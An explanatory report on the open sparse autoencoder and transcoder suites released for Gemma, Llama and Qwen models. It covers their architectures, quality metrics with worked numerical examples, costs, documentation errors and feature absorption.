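# Open sparse autoencoder and transcoder suites for open-weights models as finished deliverables

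## Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and the numbers that grade them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few parts, in the hope that people can name each part. A transcoder is similar, but it imitates one component of the model. Both are tools of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs. A single SAE covers one place in one model, so several organisations have trained suites that cover many or all layers of an open-weights model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) presented such a suite for Google's Gemma 2 models, *Llama Scope* (2024) for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) for Gemma 3. Qwen-Scope covers models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

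### Activations and superposition

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, which works on one token at a time. Each sublayer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the equations for these steps. An activation is the vector the model computes at a given layer and token, either in the residual stream or at the output of a sublayer.

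Individual entries of these vectors are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents more features (concepts such as "French text") than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks but left open how far the result applies to real ones.

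*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours represented in two dimensions. Red, green and blue point in directions 120 degrees apart, so any two directions have a dot product of −½. If only red is present, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative ones to zero recovers the original strengths exactly. If red and green are both present at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, and setting the negative one to zero leaves the right colours at half strength. If all three are present at equal strength, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero. The scheme therefore works only when few features are present at once.

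Recovering features in superposition also requires a nonlinear step. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this for two features that share a single dimension. When the features are rare enough, a readout that zeroes negative values recovers both almost completely, while any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

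### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Sparse autoencoders try to run this process backwards on a real model, where nobody knows the feature directions in advance. Given an activation $x$ with $n$ entries, the network computes

$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first formula, the encoder, compares $x$ with $M$ learned patterns (the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$), adds a bias to each result, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets nearly all of the results to zero. The second formula, the decoder, multiplies each of the $M$ resulting strengths by a learned direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) and adds up the products to rebuild the activation as $\hat{x}$.

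Each learned unit, together with its direction, is called a latent. The full set of directions is the dictionary, and $M$ is its width. The width is much larger than $n$ because the aim is to find more features than there are dimensions. In Gemma Scope, it ranges from about 16,000 to about a million. Lieberum and colleagues chose the word "latent" to distinguish the learned units from the features they are supposed to match, and it is an open question whether they do match.

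Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small over billions of activations. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write its general form as

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\,S(f(x)),$$

leaving aside some auxiliary terms. The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second charges for using many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the price.

The original recipe sets $\sigma$ to ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and $S$ to the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all the strengths. This is easy to train, but the penalty, which was meant to reduce the number of active latents, also makes every active latent too weak. If a latent with a direction of length 1 should fire at strength $a$, the loss $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$ is smallest at $f=a-\lambda/2$ rather than at $f=a$.

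Two later designs determine whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest results and sets the rest to zero. TopK needs no sparsity penalty, because $k$ fixes the sparsity directly. *Llama Scope* adopted TopK, while both Gemma suites use JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced for SAEs. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta$, leaves results above $\theta$ unchanged, and sets those below it to zero.

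Suppose four latents have encoder results of 3.0, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.4 before $\sigma$ acts, and the 0.3 is noise. ReLU keeps the first three, including the noise. Lowering every bias by 0.3 removes the noise but also reduces the two real values to 2.7 and 0.6. TopK with $k=2$ keeps 3.0 and 0.9 unchanged, and so does JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5. On another token with results of 3.0, 2.0, 0.9 and −0.4, JumpReLU keeps three latents, while TopK still keeps only two.

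JumpReLU is paired with a penalty on the number of active latents. For almost any single activation, a tiny shift in a threshold leaves that number unchanged, so the penalty's gradient is zero and ordinary gradient training cannot use it to adjust the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that the average loss over many activations does change smoothly with the threshold, and they estimated its gradient from the activations that produce values in a narrow window around the threshold. McDougall and colleagues penalised the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target, which lets the builder choose the sparsity in advance, as with TopK.

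On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs at the same sparsity, and often slightly better. But five human raters who judged 405 latents without knowing their origin found the designs about equally interpretable.

### Transcoders, skip connections and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE describes what an activation contains, but not how the model computes one activation from another. Researchers train transcoders to describe that computation. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE, but it takes the input of an MLP sublayer and learns to predict that sublayer's output, so the error term becomes $\lVert \text{MLP}(x)-\hat{y}(x)\rVert^2$.

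This helps because the residual stream is a sum. When latent $i$ in an early layer fires at strength $z_i$, it adds $z_i$ times its decoder direction to the stream, and a later latent $j$ reads the stream along its own encoder direction. The direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is therefore

$$z_i\,\bigl(d_i\cdot e_j\bigr),$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of $i$ and $e_j$ the encoder direction of $j$. Only $z_i$ depends on the text. The dot product comes from the trained weights and holds for every input. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, the path runs through the sublayer's own nonlinearity, and the strength of the connection changes with each input.

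Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a latent for Polish surnames that helps activate a later latent on one sentence. A researcher using SAEs cannot tell from that sentence whether English surnames would also help activate the later latent. Transcoders let the researcher read this from the weights for the direct path, but Shi and colleagues caution that the result describes the transcoder and holds for the model only as far as the transcoder resembles the MLP it replaces.

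How good the resemblance is depends on the recipe. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) points out that a transcoder's learning problem is harder than an SAE's, because only the SAE receives its target as input. Even so, transcoders beat SAEs on every metric in that paper's test model, whose MLPs are sparse by construction. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Lieberum and colleagues found that transcoders did worse than SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, and listed scale, training details and implementation error among the possible causes.

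One remedy is to add a skip connection, a term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ that runs straight from input to output, as in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025). Part of what an MLP does is close to linear, and the extra matrix handles that part so that no latents have to. On the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, with 32 active latents, replacing the real output with an SAE's raised the model's prediction loss by 1.10%, compared with 1.23% for a plain transcoder and 0.73% for a skip transcoder. The drawback is that the added matrix is dense, which makes the transcoder harder to interpret, and the paper leaves the interpretation of that matrix to later work.

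Researchers who trace circuits, the chains of latents behind a particular output, run into another difficulty. A concept that appears in layer 3 and persists to layer 10 may get a fresh latent in every one of those layers, and a diagram of the computation then shows eight nodes for a single idea. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, dealt with this through the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Its latents read the residual stream at one layer and may write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so the prediction for layer $\ell$ sums contributions from every layer up to it:

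$$\hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'},$$

with $a^{\ell'}$ the latent strengths at layer $\ell'$. One latent can now stand for the idea through all eight layers. McDougall and colleagues confirmed on Gemma 3 1B that CLTs need fewer nodes than single-layer transcoders to account for the same share of an output.

CLTs are large. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one on the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 latents per layer. It requires 136 decoder matrices, or about 18 billion decoder weights, for a model of roughly one billion parameters. CLTs are also imperfect substitutes for the MLPs they replace. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their best CLT, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, they add the missing error back in. This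 restores the output exactly, but they note that it does not guarantee that the substitute uses the same mechanism as the original model.

Single-layer transcoders can also support circuit tracing. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 14B the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" and traced its choice of "an" over "a" to latents for "accountant", a word the model had not yet written.

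### Four numbers, with a worked example

Release reports use the same few measures for all these networks. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error of always predicting the mean activation. An FVU of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than predicting the mean. Some papers instead report explained variance, which is one minus FVU. Delta loss is the increase in the language model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activation during the forward pass.

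This example uses an invented model whose activations have two entries, and an SAE with two latents, one per axis. Each latent subtracts 1 from its entry and applies ReLU, so it underestimates strengths, as an L1 penalty encourages. A real SAE would have far more latents than the activation has entries. The last two columns give the probability the model assigns to the correct next token.

| Token | Activation | Reconstruction | Active latents | Squared error | Probability, real activation | Probability, reconstruction |
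|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | (3, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | (0, 4) | (0, 3) | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 3 | (4, 4) | (3, 3) | 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 4 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

L0 is (1 + 1 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 1. The squared errors add up to 4. The mean activation is (2, 2), and each of the four tokens lies at a squared distance of 8 from it, for a total of 32, so FVU is 4/32 = 0.125. The prediction loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct next token. It averages 0.80 with the real activations and 1.03 with the reconstructions, so the delta loss is about 0.23.

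FVU weighs errors by their size and delta loss by their effect on the model's predictions, so the same error can make up different shares of each. Token 3 accounts for half of the squared error in the table but about three quarters of the delta loss. In Gemma Scope, SAEs on the residual stream had consistently higher delta loss than those on MLP or attention outputs, at roughly similar FVU. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this is because everything later in the model depends on the residual stream, while one sublayer contributes only a small part of it.

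The choice of baseline can make a result look better than it is. Some papers report the share of loss recovered, compared with setting the activation to zero. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, would score 98.2% by that measure. They preferred to report that GPT-4, with the SAE's output in place of its own activation, predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

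The automated interpretability score measures how well a language model can tell where a latent fires, given a written explanation of that latent. In the version that McDougall and colleagues use, a language model writes the explanation after seeing some sequences on which the latent fires and some on which it does not. It then receives the explanation with a shuffled list of sequences and has to pick out the ones on which the latent fires. Paulo and colleagues ran a similar test with 50 sequences of each sort and reported an average score of 75.8% for SAE latents on Gemma 2 2B, where guessing would give about 50%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead had a model predict how strongly the latent fires on each token and measured the correlation with the true values. The two procedures produce scores on different scales, so a score is hard to interpret unless you know which procedure was used.

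### Why quality is a curve

Lowering L0 tends to raise reconstruction error. Suppose the latents in the four-activation example read their entries exactly and the autoencoder uses TopK. With $k=2$, reconstruction is perfect, with an L0 of 1 and an FVU of 0. With $k=1$, token 3 can use only one of its two latents and is reconstructed as (4, 0), a squared error of 16, so L0 falls to 0.75 and FVU rises to 0.5. With no latents, the decoder can do no better than output the mean, which gives an L0 of 0 and an FVU of 1. These are three points on one curve, and no single point measures the dictionary's quality.

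Builders measure the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction error by training several SAEs that differ only in $\lambda$, $k$ or the target L0. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) plots such a series, in which each increase in the penalty gives fewer active latents and a larger error. A fair comparison of two methods therefore holds L0 fixed and compares the errors, as *Aligned Training* (2026) does. The tradeoff is also why Gemma Scope ships several SAEs for each site and width.

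The curve also doesn't show which of its points to use. Gao and colleagues found that a higher L0 made latents harder to explain by simple token patterns. It also made a known concept easier to find in a single latent, until L0 was so high that latents fired on a large share of text. In Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues found that reconstruction improved at higher L0, with no significant effect on their interpretability score.

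Width shifts the whole curve, but a wider dictionary can score better while its latents reveal less. In the example, adding a third latent that points along the diagonal, towards (4, 4), lowers FVU from 0.5 to 0 at the same L0 of 0.75, because with $k=1$ the new latent alone activates on token 3 and reconstructs it perfectly. If the first axis stood for French and the second for legal text, a French contract would now activate only the new latent for the combination, and neither of the original two. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly and reveal no structure.

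### A product with a parts list

To an engineering team, building a suite of SAEs and transcoders still looks like an unusually well-defined job. The Gemma Scope report lists the suite's main contents in one table of models, widths, sites and layers, and the table for Gemma Scope 2 adds the target L0 values. A manager could write either table before training starts. Each row results in a file of weights, which both teams published under a licence that allows reuse. Outsiders can check that every file exists, load it, and measure L0, FVU and delta loss themselves. The tables, files and measurements provide nearly everything needed for an acceptance test, a check agreed in advance that decides whether a deliverable is complete.

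Both Gemma reports state that there is no consensus on a reliable metric for the quality of an SAE or its latents, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues say it is unclear how well their interpretability measures track what makes SAEs useful in practice. Without an agreed and meaningful pass mark, the first question is whether a suite that scores well also helps people do something they could not do as well without it.

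The second question is how long a suite stays useful. Its weights fit the activations of the language model it was trained on, called its base model, and developers replace their models often. Google DeepMind trained a new suite for Gemma 3 only the year after it published Gemma Scope.

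## What the released suites contain, cost and report about their quality

Four suites cover every layer of at least one open-weights model. Google DeepMind built two, a group at Fudan University and two other Shanghai institutes built one, and Alibaba's Qwen team built the newest. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Qwen team's suite, which GMT8 Press (2026) says was released on 30 April. Goodfire, a company that makes interpretability tools, published one SAE for each of two Llama models. The table compares the five releases, using the builders' reports and model cards (the pages that accompany the downloads). K stands for thousand and M for million.

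| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope | Goodfire SAEs | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | August 2024 | October 2024 | By January 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, part of 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | Ten Gemma 3 models, 270M to 27B | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models |
| Layers and sites | All layers of 2B and 9B: attention output, MLP output, residual stream. Three layers of 27B. Transcoders for 2B | All layers: the same three sites, plus transcoders | One layer per model | All layers: the same three sites, plus transcoders. Crosscoders over four layers. CLTs for 270M and 1B | All layers, residual stream only |
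| Widths | 16K to 1M | 32K, 128K | Not stated | 16K and 256K at all layers, up to 1M at four | 32K to 128K |
| L0 | Several levels per site | 50 | 91 (8B), 121 (70B) | Targets from 10 to 150 | 50, 100 |
| Architecture | JumpReLU | TopK, converted to JumpReLU after training | Adapted from an Anthropic recipe | JumpReLU with Matryoshka training | TopK |
| Training text | Private, like Gemma 1's pretraining text | SlimPajama (public) | LMSYS-Chat-1M (public chats) | Private, like Gemma 3's pretraining text, plus chats | Private Qwen pretraining text |
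| Chat versions | Three layers of 9B | None | Both | All | One model of seven |
| Licence | CC-BY-4.0 | Not stated in the report | Llama community licences | CC-BY-4.0 | Qwen's own |
| Quality figures | Delta loss and FVU, as curves | Explained variance, delta loss, interpretability scores | L0 only | Delta loss, FVU and interpretability scores, as curves | No reconstruction figures |

### The parts lists

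*Llama Scope* covers four positions in each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B at two widths, which makes 256 dictionaries. Gemma Scope covers three sites at two widths in each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. That makes 408 combinations, and several levels of sparsity for each bring the total above 2,000. Qwen-Scope has two groups of SAEs for each of its seven models, with one SAE per layer in each group, for a total of 544. Gemma Scope 2, by far the largest suite, has 12 SAEs and 8 transcoders for each layer. The five sizes of Gemma 3 have 188 layers between them, so there are about 7,500 dictionaries for the pretrained and chat versions together, not counting the extra settings at four layers of each model.

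Some of the released SAEs are meant for research on SAEs themselves. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs of six widths, from 16K to 524K, at one middle layer of each of the two smaller Gemma 2 models, so that others could study the effect of dictionary width. McDougall and colleagues repeated training at one setting from different random starting weights, which lets researchers check whether two runs find the same latents.

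Transcoders are less common than SAEs. Gemma Scope has one set, for the 2B model. Llama Scope and Gemma Scope 2 have transcoders at every layer, and Qwen-Scope has none. The CLT for Llama 3.2 1B and the single-layer transcoders for Qwen-3 14B, both mentioned in the previous section, are not part of these suites.

Goodfire's release covers only layer 19 of the 8B model and layer 50 of the 70B model, so it isn't a suite in the same sense. The model cards don't give a width, but the file size allows an estimate for the larger SAE. Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* lists a 4.3 GB file of 32-bit numbers, or about 1.07 billion numbers. Each latent needs an encoder vector and a decoder vector, both with 8,192 entries, so the file has room for about 65,000 latents. Goodfire removed "toxic" latents before release and offered them to safety researchers on request. The cards refer users to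 Goodfire's online service for labels describing each latent, but the company had deprecated that service by February 2026, according to a note on its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*.

The suites also have different licences. Both Gemma suites use CC-BY-4.0, which allows reuse with credit. Qwen-Scope has its own licence, which a copy of Qwen's model card lists as "other". In its report, Qwen forbids using the tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities", and a violation automatically ends a user's authorisation. A company that wanted to steer a commercial product with these SAEs would have to find out whether this restriction applies.

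Even Gemma Scope 2, the best-documented suite, has small errors in its documentation. In the model card for the 4B chat model, McDougall and colleagues describe a folder of SAEs as trained on the 270M pretrained model. They also describe a folder of CLTs, although they state in the same card that CLTs exist only for the 270M and 1B models. The card defines "large" L0 as 60 to 150, but *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the DeepMind interpretability team's post presenting the suite, gives 90 to 150. Each SAE's configuration file lists its exact L0, so users can check the actual value. An acceptance test for a suite should cover its documentation as well as its weights, since an SAE applied to the wrong model is useless.

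### What a suite costs

An SAE trains on activations, so the builder has to run the language model over billions of tokens and then either store the activations or generate them again for each SAE. Lieberum and colleagues stored them. At one site of Gemma 2 9B, an activation is a list of 3,584 numbers, and each number takes 4 bytes. For the 8 billion tokens on which most of the SAEs trained, this gives

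$$8\times 10^{9}\times 3{,}584\times 4\ \text{bytes}\approx 1.15\times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}\approx 104\ \text{TiB},$$

where a tebibyte (TiB) is $2^{40}$ bytes. The model has 42 layers with three sites each, so all 126 sites need nearly 13 pebibytes (PiB, each 1,024 TiB). Lieberum and colleagues put the 2B and 9B models together at about 17 PiB. The 27B model, some longer training runs and a reserve of spare tokens brought the total to about 20 PiB.

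The team also used a lot of compute, more than 20% of what went into training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A 131K-wide SAE took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 activations on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, one SAE took roughly a day to process eight billion activations, or about 1.95 million batches. Gemma 2 9B has 126 sites, each with several SAEs of that width.

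*Llama Scope* describes a method that needs less storage. Stored text takes about 2 bytes per token, while an activation of Llama 3.1 8B takes about 8,000, even at half the precision that Lieberum and colleagues used. The Shanghai group therefore stored no activations permanently. The language model filled a buffer with activations, the SAE trained on them in random order, and the model refilled the buffer whenever it was half empty. This way, a single NVIDIA A100 GPU is enough to train an SAE on an 8B model, but the model has to generate the same activations again for every SAE width.

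Whether it is cheaper to store activations or generate them during training depends on how much the builder already knows about the training settings. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than generating them once more. They wanted to try many levels of sparsity and retrain SAEs at will, so storage was worthwhile. They noted that generating activations during training would be better if the exact settings were known in advance. A team that applies a published recipe to a new model knows nearly all of its settings in advance, so it might need far less storage than the first suite did.

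For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first suite, and trained more than a trillion parameters in total.

Multi-layer dictionaries were the hardest part to scale. A CLT needs a separate decoder matrix for each pair of reading and writing layers, so a model with $L$ layers needs

$$L+(L-1)+\dots+1=\frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

of them. For the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B that is 351 matrices, and for the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B it is 1,953. Single-layer transcoders would need only 26 and 62. The matrices for the 27B model would also be larger, because its activations are longer. This growth is probably why McDougall and colleagues released CLTs only for the two smallest sizes.

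For the other sizes, they offered a crosscoder as a compromise. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct it at that layer and later ones, but the crosscoder covers only four layers of the model.

McDougall and colleagues initialized each multi-layer dictionary from single-layer ones they had already trained, to save computation. They picked latents from each layer in order, from first to last. After each pick, they excluded the most similar latents in later layers so that the dictionary wouldn't start with several copies of the same concept. They then began training with a high L0 and lowered it to the target over 50,000 steps. In the crosscoder they tracked, the decoder directions stayed fairly close to where they started, which suggests that the single-layer latents were already a good approximation.

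In the introduction, McDougall and colleagues credit special software for sparse calculations with keeping the cost of multi-layer training down. In an appendix, they first say that they found no benefit in extending that software to JumpReLU SAEs at their scale, and later say that they typically trained multi-layer dictionaries with a variant of TopK in order to use it. A team that wanted to repeat this work couldn't tell from the report which account applies to the released files.

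### What the builders measured

Lieberum and colleagues tested their SAEs on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and plotted delta loss and FVU against L0 for layers throughout the 2B and 9B models. They published the results almost entirely as curves, which are useful for comparing SAEs within the suite, but it's hard to read an exact quality threshold from them.

Lieberum and colleagues also show how much a score depends on the test text. Reconstruction error is close to zero at the start of a sequence and rises quickly over the first few tokens, so testing on very short texts would make an SAE look better than it is. Of the kinds of text they tried, delta loss was lowest on formulaic mathematics problems and highest on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, which they suspect is because the training text was mostly English. Lowering the numerical precision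 made almost no difference.

*Llama Scope* reports an L0 of about 50 for its SAEs. Its plots show explained variance between roughly 0.64 and 0.76 for residual stream SAEs at layers 7, 15 and 23. Replacing the real activation with the output of the 128K-wide SAE at layer 15 raised the model's prediction loss by 0.162, which means that the probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by about 15% on (geometric) average. At layer 23, the plots show an increase in loss of about 0.3 or more. On documents of 8,192 tokens, eight times the length used in training, reconstruction error near the end was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55.

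It would be a mistake to compare these explained variances with Gemma Scope's FVU. Where FVU takes the error of always predicting the mean activation as its baseline, *Llama Scope* takes the squared length of the activation itself:

$$\text{EV}=1-\frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2}.$$

In the four-token example from the previous section, the squared errors add up to 4 and the squared lengths of the activations to 16 + 16 + 32 + 0 = 64. This formula therefore gives 1 − 4/64 = 0.94, while one minus the FVU is 0.875. A useless SAE that always outputs the mean activation would score 0.5 by this formula and 0 by one minus the FVU. Whenever the mean activation isn't zero, *Llama Scope*'s formula gives the higher score.

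The report says that residual stream SAEs generally did better than those at other positions on L0, explained variance and delta loss. But in its plots, delta loss, where lower is better, runs from about 0.05 to 2 for the residual stream and only from about 0.001 to 0.01 for attention outputs. The same pattern appears in Gemma Scope.

To test interpretability, the Shanghai group sampled 128 latents from each of six SAEs, three from the suite and three of the older ReLU type. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the 20 contexts in which each latent fired most strongly, and it scored the latent from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern with no exceptions). Latents from the two types of SAE scored about the same. The researchers checked some of the latents by hand and found about 10% uninterpretable. They point out that the test leaves out contexts in which a latent fires weakly, where the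 pattern may be less clear.

*Llama Scope* also comes closest to stating a pass mark. During training, its builders considered around 10% of latents never firing in 100,000 tokens satisfactory, and they aimed to keep latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens below 2% of the total. These rules of thumb help catch a failed training run, but a dictionary can meet both and still have latents that match nothing in the model.

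The Qwen-Scope report gives no explained variance, FVU or delta loss for any of its 544 SAEs. Its only statement about their general quality is that almost all of them ended training with a negligible number of dead latents (latents that never fire). Deng and colleagues achieved this with an extra loss term taken from Gao and colleagues. They also removed extremely large activations from the training data, so the SAEs probably reconstruct such activations poorly. In the two smaller Qwen3 models, many of these came from the first token of a sequence. Most of *Qwen-Scope* is about applications such as steering and toxic-text classification, and Deng and colleagues seem to have relied on these to show that the SAEs work.

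The missing figures would have taken little work to produce. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) published a much smaller set of SAEs for two Qwen3.5 models. Their model card, *REINS SAE*, gives an average normalised reconstruction error of 9.5% for the 2B model and 11.0% for the 4B model, at an L0 close to 128. Fewer than 1% of latents are dead in both cases. They add that such figures do not establish what any individual latent means.

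Qwen-Scope's weights are public, so outsiders can measure its quality, but not on its training text, which is private. The pretraining text behind both Gemma suites is also private. Llama Scope and Goodfire's SAEs were trained on public datasets, so anyone can repeat a test on the same kind of text. However, Goodfire reports only L0, and without a reconstruction error, L0 doesn't show where an SAE lies on the tradeoff between the two.

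McDougall and colleagues, like the builders of the first Gemma Scope, published curves. A user going by the scores alone would pick the widest SAE with the highest L0, since greater width and higher L0 both improved reconstruction without clearly reducing interpretability. In the model card, however, the team recommends a medium L0 of 30 to 60 and a width of 64K or 256K for most purposes. To choose between SAEs, they direct users to Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents and the texts that activate them, to get a "qualitative sense" of what each SAE finds. Their recommendation thus rests at least partly on judgement that their metrics don't capture.

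### What changed in Gemma Scope 2

The second Gemma suite was also meant to fix known faults in the first. The most important change was Matryoshka training. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says this training is meant to reduce feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept stops firing on some examples because a more specific latent fires instead.

This happened to the French contract in the earlier example. The SAE can reconstruct the contract's activation, (4, 4), perfectly by using either the first two latents, which represent French and legal text, or just the third, which represents the combination. If the penalty is $\lambda$ per active latent, the total is $2\lambda$ for the first option and $\lambda$ for the second, so ordinary training pushes the SAE to use the third latent. A researcher who relied on the "French" latent to detect French would miss every French contract.

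Matryoshka training orders the latents and requires both the first few alone and the whole dictionary to reconstruct the activation. Suppose the first two latents must reconstruct it alone. If only the third latent fires, the first two contribute nothing and leave a squared error of 4² + 4² = 32, so the total loss is $32+\lambda$. If the first two fire instead, both reconstructions are perfect and the loss is $2\lambda$. The general latents now give a lower loss as long as λ is below 32.

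As the earlier example also showed, this fault can improve the usual scores. DeepMind's announcement says that Matryoshka training "resolves certain flaws discovered in Gemma Scope", but the technical report contains no measurement of absorption in the new suite. It shows only that latents early in the order tend to fire more often than later ones, as they should if the method works as intended.

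A second change was a penalty on latents that fire very often. In the first suite, Lieberum and colleagues had found a cluster of latents with extremely high firing rates, which remained even in wide dictionaries. Such latents are hard to use because they are active on so much text that they do little to distinguish one passage from another. JumpReLU makes the penalty easy to add. A latent's firing rate is the fraction of activations in a batch on which it fires, so the method that estimates gradients for the L0 penalty also works here. With a strong version of the penalty, McDougall and colleagues eliminated every latent that fired more than 10% of the time.

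That result is easy to verify, so it works well as a requirement in a specification, but how much it improves the suite is less clear. McDougall and colleagues found frequently firing latents only slightly less interpretable than rare ones. The model may also have represented something real in those dense directions, which the SAE then has to spread over other latents or leave in the reconstruction error. The researchers don't report which of these happened.

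The third change was full coverage of chat models. The first suite had chat SAEs for only three layers of Gemma 2 9B, and these were trained on ordinary documents with chat markers added before and after, not on real conversations. For Gemma Scope 2, the builders took user prompts from two public datasets, had each chat model answer them, and continued training the pretrained model's SAEs on the resulting activations. This matters for research on refusals and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), since both involve the behaviour of chat models.

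Two smaller changes address weaknesses in reconstruction. Each transcoder now comes in versions with and without a skip connection, and the builders recommend the skip version because it did better in all their comparisons. They also gave a few selected SAEs a short round of further training, with a loss that combines the reconstruction error with a measure of how much the model's predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. This pushes the SAE to preserve the information the model uses, whereas ordinary training penalizes all errors of the same size equally.

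These improvements did not give the builders an agreed way to measure the suite's overall quality, and the 2025 report repeats the 2024 caveat about metrics almost word for word. The 2025 list of open problems drops Lieberum and colleagues' 2024 request for a computable measure that would track how interpretable people find a direction. Both lists include applications to real problems, but the 2025 list adds the question of whether there are downstream tasks on which researchers can compare SAEs with simple baselines, and how well SAEs do on them.

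## Tests with known features and random controls

Low L0 and low reconstruction error don't guarantee that an SAE has found a model's own features. Builders report the two together because they hope that only those features can rebuild the model's activations accurately from so few parts. Suppose a model records "this is a recipe" along the first of two axes and "this is Italian" along the second, and its later layers read the two separately. An Italian recipe produces the activation (3, 4). An SAE with one latent on each axis rebuilds this exactly, with strengths 3 and 4. An SAE with a single latent along the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) also rebuilds it exactly, with strength 5.

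As with the French contract, a penalty on each active latent favours a single latent, even though the model uses two features. The older L1 penalty also favours it, because the penalty is 5λ for the single latent and 7λ for two separate ones. A researcher who switched that latent off to remove the Italian would also remove the recipe.

The composed latent works only for activations in the ratio 3 to 4. If recipes and Italian text mostly occur apart, the SAE still needs the latents on the axes, and the composed one takes up a dictionary slot that another latent could use. So the training objective favours the true features when they vary independently and dictionary space is limited. It is least reliable when features often occur together and the dictionary is wide enough to hold many combinations.

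### Absorption

Feature absorption, which Google DeepMind tried to reduce with Matryoshka training, is an extreme case because the specific feature never occurs without the general one. For example, the word "lion" always starts with L. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that an SAE can move any share δ of the general feature into the specific latent without losing accuracy, and that the sparsity loss falls as δ rises.

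If the two features have perpendicular directions of length 1 and both have strength 1 on the token "lion", each row of this table reconstructs the token perfectly.

| Share absorbed (δ) | "Starts with L" latent | "Lion" latent | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The L1 penalty falls at every step, so gradient training can reach the last row, where the "starts with L" latent no longer fires on "lion". This failure can't be detected from the reconstruction error.

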